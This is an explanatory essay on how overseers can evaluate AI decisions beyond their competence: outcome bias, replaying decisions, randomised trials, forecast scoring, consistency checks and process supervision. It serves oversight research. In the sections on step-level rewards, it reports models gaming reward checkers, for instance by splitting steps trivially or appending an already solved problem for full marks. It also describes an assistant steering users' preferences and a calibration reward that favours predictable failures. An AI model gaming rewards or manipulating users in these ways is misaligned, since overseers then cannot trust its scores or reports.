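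Nakayashiki ran the most careful test of whether luck changes what a model does next. Many AI agents write themselves a lesson after each task and read it before the next one. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could use a tool that had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs or one that had succeeded in 50% to 70%. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then received the lesson, the last result and the full record of both tools, and chose a tool for the next run.

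This led the 11 models tested to choose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Some of these choices may be defensible, because a recent failure can mean that a tool has broken. When the record included a statement that failures were independent, which rules this out, the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points, compared with about 18 without the statement. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect.

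The instructions may be part of the explanation. After a failure, they called for the model to give recovery procedures, which assumes that something needs fixing. Human institutions do this too. Baron and Hershey remark that governments seldom hold inquiries into policies that turned out well.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one failed, while Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39% of the time. In one of its lessons, Opus called a single failure "expected variance". But these were easy cases because the record showed which tool was better. An overseer of a superhuman system has no such record for an unfamiliar decision, so a model that passed this test might still overreact to the result of such a decision.

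People make this mistake too. In an experiment by Ratner and Herbst that Lefgren and colleagues describe, most students first chose the investment with the clearly higher expected return. When they chose again, 23% of those who had been unlucky switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% of those who had been lucky.

### Hiding the result and recording the reasons

Telling judges to ignore the result isn't enough, since Baron and Hershey's students already believed that they should. Instructions work somewhat better with language models. When Nakayashiki added three sentences asking the model to judge whether the choice was sound given what was known beforehand, the rate of choosing the worse tool fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowing the model to say that nothing needed to change, cut the rate to 3.1%. Neither remedy clearly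 helped Mistral Large 4, which chose the worse tool 15% to 18% of the time with either remedy or neither.

Having reviewers grade a decision before they learn the result is safer, but the choice of cases can reveal the result. The doctors who reviewed 3,400 hospital deaths for signs of poor care knew that every patient had died. Mixing in patients who survived and removing the end of each record would have hidden this. Including survivors would also have shown how often reviewers find serious errors in cases that ended well.

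But an overseer who knows less than the system loses legitimate evidence by never looking at the result. The solution is to grade the decision first, then write down how far each possible result would move the grade, and only then look at the result. In the example of the operation, the overseer would write down 25% for a death and 9% for survival. The two risks used to calculate these figures are still guesses, but knowing about the death can't influence them.

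An overseer can also use the method of Caplan and colleagues to test the reviewers. If half of a panel sees the true result and half sees the opposite one, the gap between their grades shows how much the result is affecting them. This is easy with an AI judge, because the overseer can run it on both versions of the record in separate sessions. Some gap is reasonable if the judge can't fully assess the decision, but if its suspicion is 9% in one version and 80% in the other, it is overreacting to the result.

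Recording the reasons for a decision in advance also helps. Baron and Hershey recommend re-analysing bad results from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time, which is much easier with a written record than with memories that the result has already changed. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues (2016) that reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to a decision-maker's intentions before they gave a rating. A record also gives the judge some of the information that only the decision-maker had. If the medical system had noted which features of the scan made surgery safe, a radiologist could check them, and the overseer would have less need to rely on the patient's death. A record that no one can interpret doesn't allow this check, but it still prevents the system from changing its reasons afterwards.

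### Answering for process, for results or for both

An organisation can also change what it holds decision-makers responsible for. Many psychologists have favoured process accountability, which holds people responsible for how they decide, because laboratory studies had linked accountability for results to poorer thinking and a reluctance to abandon failing plans. Most of those studies lasted a single session, so participants had no chance to learn from their results.

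Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test with 1,850 people. Over ten months, the participants gave probabilities for up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All of them had the same training in forecasting, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

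- Outcome accountability: participants answered only for their accuracy.
- Process accountability: half of the score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated the written reasons without seeing the probabilities attached to them.
- Hybrid accountability: accuracy and process counted equally.

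Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

| Accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readers who changed their forecast after reading the reasons |
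|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate, and its lead over the process group grew during the season. The difference was much smaller for individuals than for group averages, at about 0.02 points, and individuals in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group. Chang and colleagues think that being held accountable for process kept people too close to standard practice. The scoring may also have contributed, because adding links to a forecast raises the process score whether or not the forecast improves. Better guidelines might have eliminated the difference.

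The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation, so the more persuasive explanations helped by getting more readers to change their forecasts. This may not hold for a superhuman system. The readers had similar training to the forecasters and could form their own view of the question, but someone reading a superhuman system's explanation may be unable to tell independently when it is persuasive but wrong.

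The experiment supports holding people accountable for results when there are many of them. Participants in the outcome group received about three scores a month, each for a question with a clear answer, so good and bad luck could partly cancel out over the season. Luck can't average out this way for someone accountable for the result of one large decision, who has good reason to choose whatever will be easiest to defend if it goes wrong. The hybrid condition seems the best model for an overseer with a moderate number of results, since it lost little accuracy and kept most of the gain in persuasiveness. Chang and colleagues tested only a version that weighted process and results equally, and they suggest adjusting the weights to how reliably a good process leads to good results in the task.

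## Collecting better evidence when no overseer can judge the decision directly

Much of the evidence so far came from results the overseer couldn't influence. An overseer who can run the system again, or influence what it does next, can often get much better evidence. The most direct way is to also try the options the system rejected, which requires no understanding of the decision. When that is impossible, the overseer has to rely more on what the system or a reviewer believes, and the evidence is weaker.

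### Replaying the decision

To replay a decision, the overseer returns to the moment before it, takes one option, lets the task run to its end, and repeats this many times for each option. The difference between two options' average results estimates how much better one was than the other. Replaying requires a list of options and a way to restore the situation exactly. Exact restoration is possible in board games and most software, but *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that people who work with robots can't reset the world at will.

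Luck increases the number of replays needed to compare two options. Telling a 60% chance of winning from a 55% chance takes about 1,530 runs of each option. Organisers of duplicate bridge reduce the luck of the deal by having every table play the same hands and comparing each pair's score with those of other pairs who held the same cards. An overseer can likewise give both options the same chance events, such as the same dice rolls, customers or machine failures.

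If the result of each run has variance σ² and the two runs in a pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between them is

2σ²(1 − ρ).

Compared with separate runs, which have a correlation of zero, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to a tenth, so the overseer needs a tenth as many runs. In the example with 60% and 55%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.9, which occurs when the better option wins every run that the worse one wins. The two options then give different results in only 5 of every 100 pairs, and about 150 pairs are enough.

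Pairing seldom works that well, because the options soon lead to different situations. In chess, for example, paired openings reduced the number of games needed far more in some tests than in others. Pairing works better when each chance event is tied to its cause rather than to the order in which the computer draws random numbers. Demand on 3 March should be the same in both runs even if one run has used more random numbers by then. Pairing takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth trying unless the same luck is likely to help one option and hurt the other.

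### Who plays on after the decision

The result of a replay also depends on the skill of whoever continues the task. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, where they used replay to label steps in mathematical solutions. A model continued from each step eight times, and they counted the step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and compared it with one trained on human labels.

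| Source of the step labels | Samples | Score on grade-school problems | Score on olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Average of four problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A language model reading the steps | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The scores, out of 100, come from ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. Replay did best on the easy problems and worst on the hard ones.

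The labelling rule can mislabel both bad and sound steps. Suppose a blunder cuts the chance of success from 90% to 30%. There is still a 94% chance that at least one of eight continuations will succeed, so the rule usually labels the blunder as sound. On a problem so hard that the model succeeds only 5% of the time even after a sound step, there is a 66% chance that all eight continuations will fail and the rule will label the sound step as a mistake. *GenPRM* (2025) describes the same failure on hard problems and varies the number of continuations according to difficulty. Labelling each step with its share of successful continuations did no better in Zhang and colleagues' first trial, probably because that share still depends on how hard the problem is. An overseer should instead compare the success rates before and after the step.

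Zhang and colleagues made replay more useful by keeping only the solutions where replay and the language model located the error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, but a model trained on it did about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels.

Replay measures the chance of success rather than whether each step was valid. That is the right measure of decision quality as long as the player who continues is the one who would do so in practice. A brilliant move that needs superhuman follow-up will look bad if a weak program plays on. The overseer should therefore replay with the system itself and then with a different strong player. If the better option depends on who continues, each verdict holds only for the player used in that replay.

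In a long task, the overseer may not know which decision to replay. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) finds the first error by binary search. The search replays from the middle, then from the middle of whichever half contains the error, and so on. For 100 steps, this takes about seven replay points instead of 100, but the search can miss an error that a later step repairs.

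### Randomising between options in live use

A hospital can vary how it treats the next thousand similar patients, even though it can't go back and treat the same patient differently. Whenever the system faces a certain type of decision, a random draw determines whether it takes its preferred option or a specified alternative. The overseer records the options, the probabilities used in the draw and the result. As in any randomised trial, the random draw removes confounding by indication.

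The draw doesn't have to be even. With success rates of 60% and 55%, an even split needs about 3,060 decisions, half of which use the alternative. If the system takes its preferred option 90% of the time, the experiment needs about 8,600 decisions, but only 860 use the alternative. A system that makes many decisions can therefore keep testing itself while losing little, provided its choices are usually good.

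Randomising gives a verdict on a type of decision, not on a single case. It requires many similar decisions and two options that are both acceptable to try. One decision also must not affect the results of the others, as it could if customers compared the prices a system had offered them. If the people who handle a case afterwards know which option was chosen, they may work harder on the cases that got the option they distrust.

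The overseer should randomise some choices where the system is confident, as well as those where it rates the options as nearly equal. Randomising only the nearly equal choices seems safest, but then the experiment can't detect mistakes that the system makes with confidence. The overseer should start with confident choices where a mistake would do little harm.

### Scoring predictions made beforehand

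If the overseer can't vary the decision, the system can at least state in advance how likely it thinks various results are. Intermediate results are useful because they arrive sooner and there are more of them. The overseer can score each prediction with the Brier score. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use (p − y)², half of Chang and colleagues' version, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Here is an example for one patient:

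| Event | Stated probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure stable within 6 hours | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Off the ventilator within 3 days | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| Leaves hospital alive | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.14 |

Always saying 50% would score 0.25. If an event's true probability is p and the system states q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part depends on how predictable the event is, not on the system's forecast. The second part is zero only when q equals p, so a system can best lower its score by reporting its real estimate.

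A system can predict the results of its decisions well and still make bad decisions. It is well calibrated if events to which it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. A doctor who always prescribes a drug that cures 80% of patients, and predicts an 80% chance of a cure, is perfectly calibrated but makes the wrong choice every time if another drug cures 90%. The Brier score, where lower is better, can favour worse decisions. The expected score is 0.16 for that doctor, 0.09 for one who prescribes the 90% drug and predicts 90%, and 0.0475 for one who prescribes a drug that cures 5% and predicts 5%. A system rewarded for a low Brier score therefore has a reason to choose options that it can confidently predict will fail.

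The overseer should ask for a prediction for each option, such as a 90% chance of success with one drug and 80% with the other. Normally the prediction for the rejected option can't be scored, but choosing between the options at random occasionally allows both kinds of prediction to be tested. If the system is well calibrated for both options in these randomised cases, the overseer has good reason to trust its comparison.

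Scoring also takes time. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, notes that evaluators have to wait for the events to happen, since the model has probably memorised earlier ones.

### Looking for contradictions

A consistency check can find errors without waiting for any results. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses questions whose right answers are unknown but must be related in a known way. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If its estimate for the group stage is 40%, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

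They tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). An amateur can see that each of these changes should leave the rating about the same:

| Change | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move the program recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
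| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

The rate in the top row is high partly because each board had seven altered versions and Fluri and colleagues counted the largest difference. Such boards are also rare in real games. Still, 0.09% of 200,000 is about 180 positions where a superhuman program gave inconsistent evaluations, differing by the equivalent of at least 25 percentage points in expected score. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the move it had recommended, which allowed White to force checkmate.

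The size of a contradiction sets a minimum for the error. If two estimates of the same quantity are 68% and 0%, at least one of them is wrong by 34 points or more. But a wrong estimate doesn't always mean a wrong decision, because a program can misjudge a position and still pick the best move.

Giving Leela eight times as much search cut its failures to roughly a sixth to a third of their original number. A search that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. An overseer of a strong system will probably need such a search, because the remaining contradictions are too rare to find by chance.

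Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on tasks where no correct answer was available. In 10.9% of pairs, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail but granted it when the suspect's criminal record was made worse. An overseer without legal training can see that something is wrong with such a pair of decisions.

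Those models are old, but later forecasters contradict themselves too. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured contradictions by how much a trader could be certain to earn by betting against them. If a forecaster gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the guaranteed profit in their imaginary market is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

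Probabilities of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, and 89% and 1% give about 0.06. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points, but the second error is worse because it involves near-certainties. The tested forecasters that contradicted themselves less also had better Brier scores once the events had happened. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, but other checks were almost uninformative.

This correlation helps compare systems, but it doesn't make consistency a good guide to whether a single forecast is accurate. Someone who answers 50% to everything never contradicts themselves about an event and its opposite. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove contradictions, the new answers did better on the targeted consistency checks but not on other checks, and were no more accurate.

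Yuan and colleagues had more success with a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 and news search, which still produced contradictions on questions published between May and July 2026. They trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and reconcile the answers. This cut contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Simply asking a language model to reconcile the answers removed every contradiction but made the forecasts about 4% worse.

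The errors that a consistency check finds are real, but passing the check proves little, especially if the system trained on the same checks. An overseer should keep some checks out of training and ask each version of a question in a separate session so that the system can't copy its earlier answer.

### Reviewing the steps

Process review requires steps that a reviewer can read and judge competently. Most of the experiments are in mathematics, where researchers have compared process supervision (feedback on each step) with outcome supervision (feedback on the final answer only).

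*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds of feedback on grade-school math problems. Models trained on worked solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and models trained only on whether the answer was right got 23.5% wrong. The gap was larger for reasoning errors; among solutions with correct answers, 12.4% contained a wrong step with the best method that trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% with the best process-based method. Both percentages are rough because raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to see an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

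In the same study, a reward model trained only on final answers learned to check steps anyway. Its scores agreed with human labels for the steps 85% of the time and with correctness labels for the final answers 77%. Checking the steps was probably easier for it than working out the answer.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for training on step labels on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions by a model based on GPT-4. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to choose the best of many solutions to a problem. The step-trained model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On exam questions too recent to be in the base model's training data, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained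 model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The two large reward models were trained on different data, but a smaller experiment with identical solutions gave the same ranking. Lightman and colleagues also made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient by concentrating on convincing solutions with wrong answers. An overseer with little time can do the same by reviewing decisions that looked sound but turned out badly. This finds the reviewer's blind spots faster than random sampling would, but the selected decisions can't be used to estimate how often the system errs.

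OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) acknowledged that nobody knew how far its results would extend beyond mathematics. Its labellers knew the correct final answer and could follow the mathematics, but an overseer of a superhuman decision has neither advantage.

### Step-level rewards since 2025

Process supervision has not always worked in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a leading reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model's first version was trained using rule-based checks of the final answer and its format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project but dropped them because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and check, and the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model.

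Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had more success. A model checked every step 16 times, and a majority vote on each step provided the labels for training a reward model, with no human labels or known answers. They then used this reward model to train a small mathematics model:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Known final answers | 43.9% |
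| Step checker without written reasons | 44.1% |
| Step checker that writes a reason for each judgement | 47.4% |

Checking steps clearly helped only when the checker wrote out its reasons. Even then, the reward was the checker's verdict on the whole solution, given after checking the steps. When Rahman and colleagues also rewarded the share of steps marked correct, the model split simple operations into many trivial steps. Under another reward formula, it put the whole solution into a single step. Before the researchers restricted the format, the model also learned to append an unrelated problem it had already solved, and the checker gave it full marks.

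They also found something like outcome bias in a checker that knew the correct answer. It tended to approve flawed steps when the solution reached the correct answer and reject sound steps when it didn't. Reward models trained on its labels did slightly worse than those trained on the majority votes of checkers that had not seen the answer.

Later work combines the two kinds of feedback. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each step of a solution and then predict whether the answer was right, rewarding it only for the prediction. The model became strong at checking steps after training on about 3,200 solutions. *ProCredit* (2026) runs a task's acceptance checks while an AI agent is still working. Training improved when the agent got credit at the turn where it made progress, but not when the same progress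 was added to its total score. Such checks are attractive to an overseer because they test the state of the work rather than the agent's account of it.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, reports that the best reward scheme depends on model size. Jia and colleagues proved that outcome supervision needn't be much harder than step-level supervision when the data cover the possible steps well. Experiments so far suggest that step-level feedback helps when the checker is reliable and the model can't easily game it, two conditions that are unusually easy to meet in mathematics.

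### For and against relying on process

Ought argues for process supervision even where outcome-based systems currently perform better. If developers train a whole system on its results, its parts soon stop having separate meanings, and it is hard to go back. A commenter on Ought's post doubted that developers would resist training on results, because anyone running a process-based system would face strong pressure to optimise it that way. Another reader replied that developers have their own reason for caution, since a system trained only on results may behave unexpectedly in new conditions.

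Uesato and colleagues also argue that an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction may gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, the assistant gets no reward for the later change in preferences. This protection fails if the raters can't recognise a manipulative action.

The main objection is that reviewers reject good decisions they don't understand, as Michael Redmond nearly did with move 37. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chips. Anyone can reward a layout for using less power and space, but judging the separate design choices takes an expert, and even an expert may be unable to judge the choices in a superhuman layout.

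Suppose 10% of a system's unusual decisions are bad, and reviewers reject 80% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. Then only about 18% of the rejected decisions are bad, so reviewers with a veto would block more than four good decisions for every bad one. Reviewers can also approve bad decisions, because a fluent argument may hide a mistake. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that process reward models sometimes give high scores to wrong but fluent solutions.

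Objections therefore deserve different weights. A misread blood test or an incorrect sum is an error whoever made it, and should stop the decision until someone corrects it. The objection that no expert would do this is a reason to collect more evidence, by replay or a trial if possible. Checking the reviewers' objections also helps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to verify mathematical proofs and added a second check on the problems the model reported, which removed many that did not exist.

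### Choosing a method for three decisions

The obvious way to judge a surprising move in Go is to replay the game from that position. The overseer plays out at least 1,530 games with the move and as many with each serious alternative. Go has no dice rolls for paired games to share, so pairing probably won't reduce the number of games needed by much. The system should play both sides in one set of games and face a differently trained program in another. If the actual opponent matters, as Lee Sedol did, the overseer also needs a model of that opponent, and the verdict will be only as good as the model. With little extra computation, the overseer can also check whether the system's evaluation stays the same when the board is rotated or reflected, since all eight orientations of a Go position are equivalent.

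To test an unusual drug dose, a doctor can alternate it with the usual dose in random order in the same patient, if the condition is stable and the drug wears off quickly, as some blood pressure tablets do. This nearly replays the decision and shows which dose works better for that patient. For an emergency such as septic shock, the hospital has to randomly assign different patients to each dose, with ethical approval and using only doses that doctors consider defensible. Showing that a dose cuts deaths from 30% to 27% takes about 3,500 patients in each group. Detecting a five-point difference in blood pressure takes only about 140 in each group if patients typically vary by 15 points, but better blood pressure doesn't guarantee that more patients live. Until the trial is done, a pharmacist can check the dose for interactions and wrong units, and the overseer can check whether the recommendation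 changes sensibly with the patient's weight or kidney function, though neither check can establish that the unusual dose is better.

Suppose an AI adviser recommends that a manufacturer stop selling through shops and sell only online. The company can make the full change only once, so the best evidence may come from testing it in some regions first. If the company can switch 20 randomly chosen regions and leave 20 others as they are, it has an experiment, although a weak one if customers shop across regional borders.

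If it can't, the overseer should have the adviser predict milestones for both the new strategy and the old one, and ask it the same question in several separate sessions, changing irrelevant details each time. Suppose a sound strategy has an 80% chance of meeting each of ten milestones and a poor one has a 60% chance. An overseer who starts out 50% confident that the strategy is sound should become about 87% confident if it meets nine milestones, but only 48% confident if it meets seven. These figures overstate the evidence because they treat the milestones as independent, when one recession could make the company miss several at once.

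Most of the judgement will have to come from reviewing the plan before anyone knows how it turns out. Ought suggests a compromise for business advisers. People narrow the choice to actions that look about equally good in advance, and the one with the best predicted long-term results is chosen. This limits the harm a bad prediction can do, but also rules out any strategy that only the adviser can see is good. A board that wants to allow such strategies should insist on a version it can reverse, because it may never find out whether the original decision was right.
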